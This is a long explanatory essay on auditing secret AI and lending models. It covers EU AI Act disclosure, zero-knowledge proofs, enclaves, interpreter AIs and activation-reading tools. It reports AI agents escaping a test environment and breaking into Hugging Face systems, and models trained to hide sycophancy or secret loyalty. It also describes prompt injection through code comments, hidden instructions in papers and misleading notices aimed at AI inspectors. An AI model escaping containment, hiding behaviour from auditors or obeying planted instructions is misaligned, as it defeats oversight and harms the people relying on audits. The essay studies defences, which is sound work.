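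It is unclear whether an applicant whom a bank refuses today can rely on Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended start dates, which don't postpone Article 86 beyond 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. If the decision was fully automated, the applicant can still use the GDPR, as CK did.

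Article 86 should make the most difference when a person takes the final decision, such as a loan officer who refuses an applicant after seeing the model's score. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, which reproduces part of the text, shows that the decision must be based on the system's output but need not be fully automated. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations", but that wording leaves a lot of room for argument about how detailed they must be.

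### Giving each recipient what they need

The court ruling and the AI Act share the idea that people should receive the information their task requires. An applicant needs to know what counted against her, while a regulator may need to know exactly how much it counted. The AI Act takes a similar approach to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with rules that Margoni and King (2026) describe as a tiered system. Authorities can ask for technical documentation, companies that build on a model get information about its abilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

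The table applies the same idea to a system that judges people. The last column lists the attacks that each disclosure could help.

| Recipient | What they need to do | What they receive | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person judged | Understand and contest the decision | The data used, the main reasons, and changes that would have altered the result | Gaming, copying a simple model, and reconstructing her data if her letter leaks |
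| Customer | Use the system properly | Its outputs, and instructions on its accuracy, limits and known risks | Evasion through known weaknesses, and copying through many queries |
| Regulator | Check that the company obeys the law | Technical documents and, in a dispute, trade secrets | Any of the attacks in this table, if the documents leak |
| Auditor | Test the company's claims | Answers to queries and sometimes the model's internals, company records and interviews with staff | Copying the model and extracting training data |
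| Public | Hold the company to account | Summaries and redacted reports | Gaming, if they describe the rules closely |

These groups overlap, since a rival lender could license the model and become a customer, or have its employees apply for loans and collect the letters. Honest applicants can also pool what they receive, as German volunteers did with their credit records. A company should therefore consider what many recipients could learn together, not only what one letter reveals.

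Regulators and auditors could do the most damage if they lost the information they hold. According to Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the duty to protect source code applies to the authorities and anyone else involved in applying the AI Act. Authorities may also request only the data they need, and must secure it and later delete it. Other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the authority that supervises the system. This helps them investigate discrimination, but more people will handle the documents.

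### Why auditors want more than black-box access

Auditors with black-box access have many of the same difficulties as attackers, because they can find only the failures that their queries trigger. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than this. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures, examine parts of a model separately, and retrain it slightly to see whether a dangerous ability is still there. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents on how a company trained and tested its model, and proposed that they could work on the company's premises or through a controlled interface, so that the parameters never left the company.

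More recent research suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, the number of queries each could make, and how much of the audited model each could access.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access to the model's internals. Internal access was decisive in another task, which was to catch a company that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, as a dishonest lender might do to look fairer. In the last task, the networks looked for lies told by four large language models. Seeing one layer of the models' internal calculations was crucial, but deeper access did not always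 help with new kinds of lies.

A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer auditors more queries or more computing power instead. At the bank, an auditor could look for discrimination by submitting many pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. An auditor who suspected the bank of faking its answers would need more access. But the tests of group differences used small models with five inputs and artificial data, so they can't show how many queries a real audit would take.

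Other studies also give mixed evidence on whether more access helps auditors. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which a team that could see a model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. In another study, lie detectors that used a model's internals performed only slightly better than those that did not.

Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

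### The access agreements of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced longer-term arrangements. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to what its employees have. Anthropic compared them to government examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

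OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

An agreed scope limits what an assessor can learn about the company, but it may also stop them from following up an unexpected finding. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend letting auditors adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge, and making rules to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so neither includes such rules.

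Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors deep access under strict conditions. For example, a company could show its most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a confidentiality agreement. The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

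Several of them work for organisations that would benefit from more audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their comparison with other industries is still reasonable, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. But a confidentiality agreement mainly lets a company punish a leak afterwards. Two technical methods are meant to prevent leaks by keeping the secret from the auditor.

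### Proving a statement about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The bank could use one to prove that it applied the same secret formula to every applicant.

The bank begins by publishing a commitment to each of its four numbers. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the number inside and the bank can't later replace it. With one common type, anyone can add commitments together or multiply them by a known number, and the result is a commitment to the answer. The refused applicant has an income of 2, debts of 3.9 and one year in her job, so she can calculate

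C(s) = 2·C(w₁) + 3.9·C(w₂) + 1·C(w₃) + C(b)

where C means "a commitment to" and s is her score. She now has a sealed envelope that must contain −0.4, although she can't open it.

The bank next proves that it knows what is inside. It picks a random number r and sends her C(r). She replies with a random number c of her own, and the bank sends back

t = r + c·s

She checks that a commitment to t equals C(r) + c·C(s). Because r is random and secret, she learns nothing about her score from t. A cheat who didn't know the score could prepare a correct reply to only one value of c, so he would almost certainly fail if c had billions of possible values. The bank uses similar proofs, one for each binary digit, to show that the score is below zero. Real systems work on the same principle, but use whole numbers and add further randomness to hide each commitment's contents.

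The applicant learns that the sealed weights led to her refusal. If other applicants receive proofs based on the same commitments, they know that the bank judged them all by one formula. An auditor could ask for proof of other statements, such as that a model gives no weight to an applicant's sex.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to training data. The developer commits to both its data and its model, and proves that it trained the model on that data. It can then answer an auditor's question, such as whether the data included a certain copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is right. This worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. It kept the parameters secret but not the model's general design.

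Proving time is a serious obstacle for large models, because a proof for a neural network has to cover many more operations than one for the bank's formula. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that normally takes seconds at most. Checking a proof is much faster, and theirs was under 200 kilobytes. Proof methods have probably become faster since then, but models have also grown.

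A proof also covers only the exact statement being proved. The bank could correctly prove that its formula ignores sex even if the formula used a person's occupation, which might have nearly the same effect. It could also enter a false income and still prove that it had calculated the score correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent model extraction, because a rival can still learn the boundary from the bank's decisions.

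### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Auditors sometimes need to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees the questions in a safety test may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then look safer than it is. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 language models. Auditors could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but few companies would hand over the parameters of their best models.

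Trask and colleagues use an enclave to keep the questions and the model secret. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets outsiders recognise the chip's signature. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the company that owns the computer should see only scrambled data.

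The auditor also has to know what software the enclave is running, since a program could be written to send the questions to the model's developer. As each piece of software loads, the chip calculates its hash, a short code that changes if the software does. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. If the software is open source, the auditor can build a copy, calculate its hashes and compare them with the signed list.

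A double-blind test then goes as follows:

1. The developer or the auditor starts an enclave. Whoever does so can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side checks the attestation separately.
3. The developer uploads the model and the program that runs it. The auditor uploads the questions and the program that marks the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's program. Either can hide parts of its own, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave.
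5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

An early trial in 2024, with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, used only an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of test data. The new trial used Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit auditing institute, tested it with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions.

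Enclaves need much less computing power than zero-knowledge proofs. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA, which made the graphics processor they used. They found that legal agreements and code reviews were a greater obstacle than computing power.

The trial required AVERI to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. Some of the software that ran Gemini was Google's own, and neither AVERI nor the approved list of operations could cover all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. The test ran on Google's cloud computers, so the model's developer owned the hardware that was supposed to keep the questions secret from it. The test would have been stronger on an outside company's cloud.

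The method will also be harder to use with larger models. The trial needed one graphics processor, but models with trillions of parameters need many, and the connections between them must be encrypted too. The enclave itself also does not show an auditor why a model gave an answer. It can only run the tests that both sides approve, although one proposal would place an AI inside an enclave to read a company's code.

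### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection that enclaves offer. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow read secrets from Intel's enclaves, including keys that sign attestations, by exploiting the way processors carry out some instructions early to save time. The attack showed that software alone could sometimes get data out of an enclave. Intel responded with updates.

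Other attacks need physical access to the computer. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to observe the encrypted data travelling between a processor and its memory. The chips encrypted the same data at the same memory location in the same way every time, so the researchers could use repeated patterns to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and read everything that people send to it. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could undermine the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors.

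The Gemini trial used the same Intel and NVIDIA technologies. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory, and would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the enclave's guarantees. *TEE.fail* contradicts this, because its attack worked without the manufacturer's help. There is no sign that anyone attacked the trial.

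Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their enclaves are designed to resist, so a software update may not stop them. The danger is greatest when the company that owns the computer also has a reason to look inside. An auditor could reduce it by insisting on a data centre that the developer doesn't control, with guards, cameras and records of who has opened each machine. The developer would then have to trust the data centre with its model.

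## The proposal that an independent AI read another AI's code

An enclave protects a company's secrets by limiting an auditor to tests that both sides have approved. Another proposal would let a separate AI, called an interpreter AI, read everything and report only its conclusions to people. At the bank, it could read the program, the four numbers and the loan records, and tell a regulator whether the bank considers applicants' sex. The bank could then account for its system without showing the regulator the formula.

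### Early versions of the idea

In *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, imagined a bank accused of refusing loans to too many Black applicants. The bank has let an AI program make these decisions for three years, and says it ruled out the use of race or any substitute for it, such as a postcode. A court would want to know whether somebody programmed the discrimination or the program learned it from the data, because the law punishes deliberate offences more severely. The Etzionis argued that no human expert could find this out by reading the program, so the court would need another AI.

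They called such programs AI Guardians. If a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan, a guardian called an interrogator would report whether the program had used stolen hospital records or had legally inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements. A companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, adds other kinds, such as a monitor in a self-driving car that makes sure the car doesn't learn to speed from other drivers. A guardian would not have to be more intelligent than the system it checks, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects.

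Etzioni and Etzioni also claimed that guardians would need only a tiny fraction of the time and resources that human auditors do, and would protect trade secrets and privacy better because they have no motives or interests of their own. The argument about motives is weak, because a program that has no use for a secret may still give it away to someone who asks the right question. Etzioni and Etzioni don't explain how an interrogator would do its work. They argue that people can't trace a program's decisions because it keeps no record of its steps, but the lack of records would hamper an AI too.

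The World Economic Forum's *Why we might need an 'interpreter', to build our trust in AI* describes a 2017 proposal by the computer scientists Kate Saenko and Trevor Darrell. A second neural network would have access to the first network's workings and input, and would explain the first network's choices in words as they happened. If a self-driving car stopped because it couldn't tell a pothole from a shadow, the second network could explain this and ask the passenger what to do. Saenko and Darrell wanted a separate network because having the first one explain itself would probably slow it down. Their aim was to help people trust and correct AI rather than to keep secrets, so an attacker could use these explanations like any others.

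Oren Etzioni took a different approach in 2019. In *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, he and Li proposed testing an AI from outside with large numbers of hypothetical cases. An automated auditor might change a defendant's sex, or move loan applicants to a historically minority neighbourhood, and see whether the decisions changed. They expected less resistance to this approach because companies would not have to reveal their code or data.

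| Proposal | What the second AI would read | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Etzioni and Etzioni | The program under investigation and the source of its information | Whether it broke the law, and whether anyone intended this |
| Saenko and Darrell | A network's internal workings and input | The reasons for each choice |
| Etzioni and Li | Only the answers to test cases | Signs of bias or unreliable behaviour |

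Etzioni and Li also imagined guardians that build their own models of an AI from its answers, which would be model extraction for a good purpose. At the bank, the guardian could work out the whole formula from four exact scores, and it would then have to protect its copy as carefully as the bank protects the original.

### A language model as a trusted third party

By 2025, language models could read code and answer questions about it, which made the idea much more practical. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argued that a capable model could act as a trusted third party that sees both sides' secrets. In its simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a model, a prompt, and a rule that the model may answer only "first" or "second". Each person enters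 their wealth, and the model answers and keeps neither number.

The proposal requires a model that keeps no memory, so that it can't carry one company's secrets into another company's audit. The system around the model has to control what goes in and comes out, and let both sides check that it is using the agreed model and prompt. The model also has to be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues accept that current technology only partly meets these conditions.

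One proposed example is a private code auditor. In the trial of secret test questions on Google's Gemini, the outside auditors had to trust some of Google's own software because they couldn't read it. With a private code auditor, the user would first state their concerns, for instance that the software might send their questions to the developer. A public model would then check the private code for those problems, and its result would become part of the attestation. An ordinary attestation proves only which code is running, while this one would also include the model's assessment of whether that code is acceptable.

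Shumailov and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. Cryptography relies on mathematical assumptions for its security, but here security depends on the model's judgement, and nobody can prove that an answer to a loosely worded question is right.

Shumailov and colleagues also showed that a model could do badly on a precise question. They generated a thousand random networks of up to 25 points, gave each point a colour, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually right, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. That model is now several generations old, and a short conventional program could do this check perfectly. The model was better at writing such a program than at doing the check. They therefore suggest combining models with conventional code and cryptography, which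 could handle the exact questions.

### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype for auditing private code. It involves a verifier, who wants to know something about the code, the code's owner, and an auditor, which is a language model working from inside an enclave. An audit goes as follows:

1. The owner signs a ticket that limits how many questions the verifier may ask, for example 40, and how many times the auditor may consult the code for each question, for example 50.
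2. The auditor starts up in the enclave. Its own program is public, so both sides can check from the attestation that they are dealing with the right one.
3. The owner calculates a hash of every file and signs the list. If a file later fails to match its hash, the audit stops, so the owner can't swap files halfway through.
4. The verifier has an AI of its own, which breaks a broad question into narrow ones. To find out whether the code does what a research paper describes, it might ask about each component in turn.
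5. For each narrow question, the auditor lists, searches and reads files, and then answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other reply.
6. The owner and the auditor both sign the answer, together with a hash that covers everything the auditor requested and received.

The last hash comes from a chain like the one proposed for encrypted reasoning traces:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

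Here H is the hash function, qᵢ is the auditor's i-th request, and aᵢ is the owner's reply. The chain starts with the list of files and the ticket. Altering or removing a request would change every later hash, so neither side can rewrite the record.

The auditor also writes a full report with its reasons, but encrypts it so that only the owner can read it. The owner could show this report to a court. The verifier's AI can combine many yes-or-no answers into a fairly detailed summary, but it never receives the auditor's reasons for them.

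The limit on questions also limits how much the verifier can learn. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to give away a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a large program.

It would not protect the bank, whose secret is only four numbers. A rival posing as a verifier could find each number to about one part in a thousand by asking ten questions, each of which halves the remaining range. Rowstron suggests that the owner could approve each question in advance. This would stop the rival, but it would also let a dishonest bank refuse awkward questions from a regulator.

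### How well it worked

Rowstron first used the system on its own code. His draft paper described limits on questions, and the audit found that he had not yet programmed them.

He then used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to audit the public code of 21 published computer science projects, asking five questions about each. To test whether the answers depended on the evidence, he repeated the audits, giving the verifier a paper about one of the other projects. The wrong paper should have changed the answers to the first two questions in the table, but not the others, which concern only the code.

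| Question | Should the wrong paper change the answer? | Answers that changed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | Yes | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | Yes | 19 |
| Does it seem complete and tested? | No | 6 |
| Is it good enough for production, or a prototype? | No | 4 |
| Is its cryptography correct? | No | 8 |

The system did well on the first two questions. With the wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". With the right paper, 37 were "yes", and Rowstron thought the five "no" answers were probably correct too. One project's public code, for instance, mentioned the project's name but lacked the components its paper described. Still, recognising an unrelated paper is fairly easy. A dishonest company would be more likely to submit code that was almost right, so the missing limits in Rowstron's own program are better evidence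 that the system can catch a real discrepancy.

The other answers were less stable. Five of the eight changed answers about cryptography switched between "yes" and "no", although the code and the question were the same. A company that needed such an answer to get a licence could reasonably ask for a second audit.

Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code and papers, review the answers from the first round. The tool disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, in some cases only with the reasons given. It agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions. In one project, it found no sign of the insecure home-made cryptography that the audit had reported. The review may have missed other mistakes, because the tool used the same underlying model as the audit and had access to the audit's answers. Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

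With the right paper, each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, and the auditor consulted the code between 204 and 1,046 times. The system spent nearly all of this time waiting for the language model. Rowstron doesn't say how much the audits cost.

Rowstron's tests show more about the auditor's judgement than about its ability to keep the code secret. His computer had no suitable enclave, so he simulated one, and the auditor sent parts of the code to Google's servers, where Gemini ran. A company would have to trust Google or run a smaller model inside the enclave, and a smaller model would probably make more mistakes. Rowstron also checked the protocol with formal verification tools, which confirmed that its messages don't expose the code to the verifier or an eavesdropper. But those proofs don't cover the auditor's judgement, which an owner might try to influence by hiding instructions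 in the code.

### Answers in full sentences

A yes-or-no answer limits both how much a model can reveal and how much it can explain. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) tried to let a model write freely without revealing secrets. They ran models with seven to nine billion parameters in a real enclave on Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

The enclave alone doesn't stop the model from repeating a secret in its answer. When Duddu and He asked questions designed to extract sensitive details, the unprotected models revealed some in 49% to 100% of their answers.

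The first defence was to search for changes to the model's internal calculations that would make it reveal a secret, then train it to keep the secret despite those changes. The second defence had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Together, they reduced the share of answers that leaked the secret to between 0% and 4%.

The tasks were to answer questions about a private document, find what several private collections had in common, and answer questions from a private database. None involved code. The secrets were details such as names, places and dates, which software can recognise. Trade secrets are harder to spot. For example, the sentence "one more year in the job makes up for $5,000 of debt" would reveal how two of the bank's weights compare without quoting either. Duddu and He also call their leak rates a lower bound, because they counted only the details their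 software marked as sensitive.

The protected models usually did the tasks almost as well as the unprotected ones. In the worst case, a model's score for finding what the collections had in common fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1. Accuracy on tests of general knowledge and common sense fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

An answer took two or three seconds to write and about nine more to check. If it needed rewriting, the total was about 40 seconds. Creating the attestations added less than 0.2% to the running time. Duddu and He cite a cryptographic method that keeps the whole calculation secret but takes about five minutes per token for a model of similar size. Their own method is faster but relies on the enclave being secure, and they left attacks on enclaves out of their study.

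### What code can't explain

An AI that reads code could tell a regulator a lot about a lender. If the bank replaced its formula with a neural network, the training code would show which facts about applicants the bank used and what it trained the network to predict. The code that runs the network would show what the bank did with the network's output. An interpreter AI could find a hidden rule that refused everybody from one district, or an exception for the directors' friends.

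But the code would be the same whatever the network had learned, so reading it wouldn't show why the network refused a particular applicant. For that, the interpreter AI would need the network's parameters and its activations, the numbers the network calculates between input and output. In the bank's original formula, the activations are just the points that each fact adds or takes away, which anyone can understand. A language model can produce billions of activations, and people can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

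Researchers have built many tools for studying activations, and language models can now choose and run these tools themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that searches a model's activations for a pattern that reveals a person's gender. If the agent finds such a pattern, it can alter it and see whether the model's output changes. At the bank, this could detect a network that inferred applicants' sex from their occupations.

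### AI that answers questions about another model's activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. They first run the model under inspection on some text and record its activations. They then put a question to a specially trained version of the same model, the oracle. The question contains placeholders, and at each one they combine a recorded activation with the oracle's own:

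h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars denote the magnitude of a vector. The formula scales v to the same magnitude as h so that neither overwhelms the other. The oracle then continues from h′ and writes its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. The tasks included classifying reviews as positive or not and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the training took 90 hours on one graphics processor, or less time on several. The oracles did not need retraining when the model under inspection was trained further.

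They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. Another model followed secret instructions hidden in coded text. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than the best black-box method.

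Another kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into text that contains enough information to reconstruct them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the problem that researchers train each autoencoder for one model, but an auditor is more likely to receive a version that the company has since modified. Training a new autoencoder for every version would cost more than the audit.

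The study therefore tried existing tools, without retraining, on modified models that were hiding secret words. When three modified models processed the same text, the tool gave three different answers, and it named another model's word in at most 2.8% of places. The text alone can't explain that difference, so the tool must have been reading something in the activations, not simply guessing from the text as critics had suspected.

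### Is it better to look inside or ask questions?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help an AI carry out a whole investigation. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

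The inspecting AI succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the inspected model's internals. A helper model wrote many different openings, and the inspected model continued them outside the usual chat format, which sometimes made it reveal what it had learned to hide.

Tools that used the model's internals were less helpful. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

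Part of the problem was the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes made little use of a tool, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from the results. Newer and stronger models may do better.

These results weaken the case for letting an interpreter AI see everything from the start. A regulator could begin with queries and ask for internal access only if it suspected the bank of faking its answers. Goyal and colleagues found internal access decisive in that situation.

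*Activation Oracles* and *AuditBench* both looked for secrets that researchers had planted, so the right answers were already known. An explanation of an ordinary loan refusal is harder to test, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. An interpreter AI might give the applicant a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the network's decision.

### Comparison with human auditors and proofs

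| Method | What it can check | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human auditors | Code, documents, company practice and what staff tell them | The auditors' skill and discretion |
| AI that reads code | Loosely worded questions about large programs | The AI's judgement, and that the company runs the code it submitted |
| AI that reads internals | Signs of hidden knowledge or behaviour | The AI's interpretation, which is often wrong |
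| Zero-knowledge proof | Exact statements, such as that a secret formula gave a certain score | That the inputs were true and the statement was the right one to prove |

The Etzionis' claim that AI would be faster than human auditors now looks plausible, since Rowstron's system needed at most about an hour and a half to answer five questions about a program. Neither his study nor *AuditBench* compared AI with human auditors, so they don't show which makes fewer mistakes. One clear advantage of AI is that its operator can erase what it has read, while a human auditor who leaves for a rival lender will still remember what he read.

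Human auditors can look beyond what a company submits. They can ask why a document is missing, interview the staff who handle complaints, or compare the incomes in the bank's records with real payslips. An AI confined to a set of files can't do this. Cryptographic proofs don't solve the problem either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof verifies the calculation but not the truth of the input.

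Rowstron's system also can't show that a company uses the code it submitted. The bank could pass the audit with a fair program and judge its customers with another. The private code auditor proposed by Shumailov and colleagues would avoid this, because it checks the code running in an enclave. The bank could prove exact statements with zero-knowledge proofs, so the regulator would need the AI's judgement only for questions too vague to prove, such as whether the program handles complaints fairly.

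## What can go wrong with an interpreter AI

An interpreter AI would let a regulator learn about the bank's program without reading it, but every answer would still reveal something about the program. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, which is enough to tell which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

Suppose the bank gives each application a fraud score and investigates those that reach a secret threshold, a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Someone could find the threshold in ten yes-or-no questions, starting with whether it is at least 512. Each answer halves the number of possible values, and there are 1,024, or 2¹⁰, to begin with.

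A 128-bit encryption key has far too many possible values to guess, but someone could learn it in 128 questions by asking about one bit at a time. Learning a terabyte of model parameters the same way would take 8 trillion questions, because a terabyte holds 8 trillion bits.

| Secret | Yes-or-no questions needed | Audits needed, at 40 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud threshold | 10 | 1 |
| 128-bit key | 128 | 4 |
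| One terabyte of parameters | 8 trillion | 200 billion |

A limit on questions therefore protects a large model far better than a small secret. In Rowstron's system, the limit applies to each session, so someone who got four sessions could learn the whole key. The owner could instead set one total limit across sessions and verifiers, since verifiers might share their answers. Removing keys and passwords from the files before the audit would be even safer. If the regulator wanted to check how the bank used its fraud threshold, the bank couldn't remove the threshold and would need to screen out questions that narrowed down the number.

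A limit on the number of questions also doesn't account for how harmful each answer is. A single answer could reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data, which is the whole aim of membership inference.

Screening answers is easiest when the AI can give only a few fixed replies. Rowstron's filter blocks everything else, so a verifier can't trick the auditor into quoting the code. But the time the auditor takes to answer could also leak information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. Duddu and He, whose system answers in sentences, pad every answer to the same length before the enclave releases it, so that the response time doesn't show how much the model wrote. They also need a second model to look for indirect descriptions of a secret, which is much harder than checking that an answer is one of four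 allowed words.

### Instructions hidden in the code

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it inspects as one sequence of text and can't always tell them apart. Programmers put comments in code to explain it to other people, and the computer ignores them when it runs the program. But an AI that reads the code also reads the comments, so a dishonest company could add comments meant to change the AI's conclusion.

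Some academic authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists papers with such instructions, found in a search on 7 July 2025. Many demanded a positive review, and at least one specified which strengths to praise. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) puts the number of papers at 18 and notes that the instructions were often in white or microscopic text. It also cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised AI reviewers' ratings and led them to report fewer weaknesses.

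Software can remove invisible text, but that would not stop subtler attempts to influence an interpreter AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. A bank could similarly describe a discriminatory rule in reassuring language, which a filter for hidden instructions would not detect.

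Some real code contains text meant to mislead AI inspectors. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, uses AI to look for abuse. In March 2026 it found a script containing thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, meant to convince AI inspectors that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes how the company then added similar notices to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and had seven models inspect them.

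The models flagged 67% of the original scripts on average. They flagged only 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of the file, but 99% when the notices made up more than a quarter of it. Cloudflare concluded that a few notices can mislead a model, but many look suspicious.

File size may explain part of this pattern. The models flagged nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, with or without notices. The same notices take up a smaller share of a large file, so the group with the lowest share probably included many large files that the models would have missed anyway. An interpreter AI might therefore overlook a hidden rule in a long program even if nobody tried to deceive it. Cloudflare recommends removing comments, replacing variable names with neutral ones, and concentrating on a program's own code instead of the standard components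 it includes.

With 1,000 or more notices, some of the strongest models returned garbled answers or refused to answer. An automated audit should count either result as a failed inspection, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad report by making the inspector break down.

### How often AI code reviewers fail

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models on 100 programs that each had one security flaw. The five commercial models missed 4% to 11% of the flaws, and the three open-source models missed 28% to 47%. False comments in the code, such as a claim that a security team had approved it, had no statistically significant effect on how many flaws any model missed.

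This is encouraging, but most of the programs were only 15 to 60 lines long. Thornton also wrote the comments in advance, while a real attacker could revise them after seeing how a model responded.

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, found a much larger effect when the false claim came in a description sent with the code. They proposed changes that would bring back real flaws that projects had fixed, and described the changes as security improvements or urgent repairs. This fooled GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in 35% of cases on the first attempt. It fooled Claude Code, which reviewed changes without human help, in 88% of cases when the attacker could revise the description after each review. The samples were small, with 34 proposed changes for Copilot and 17 for Claude Code.

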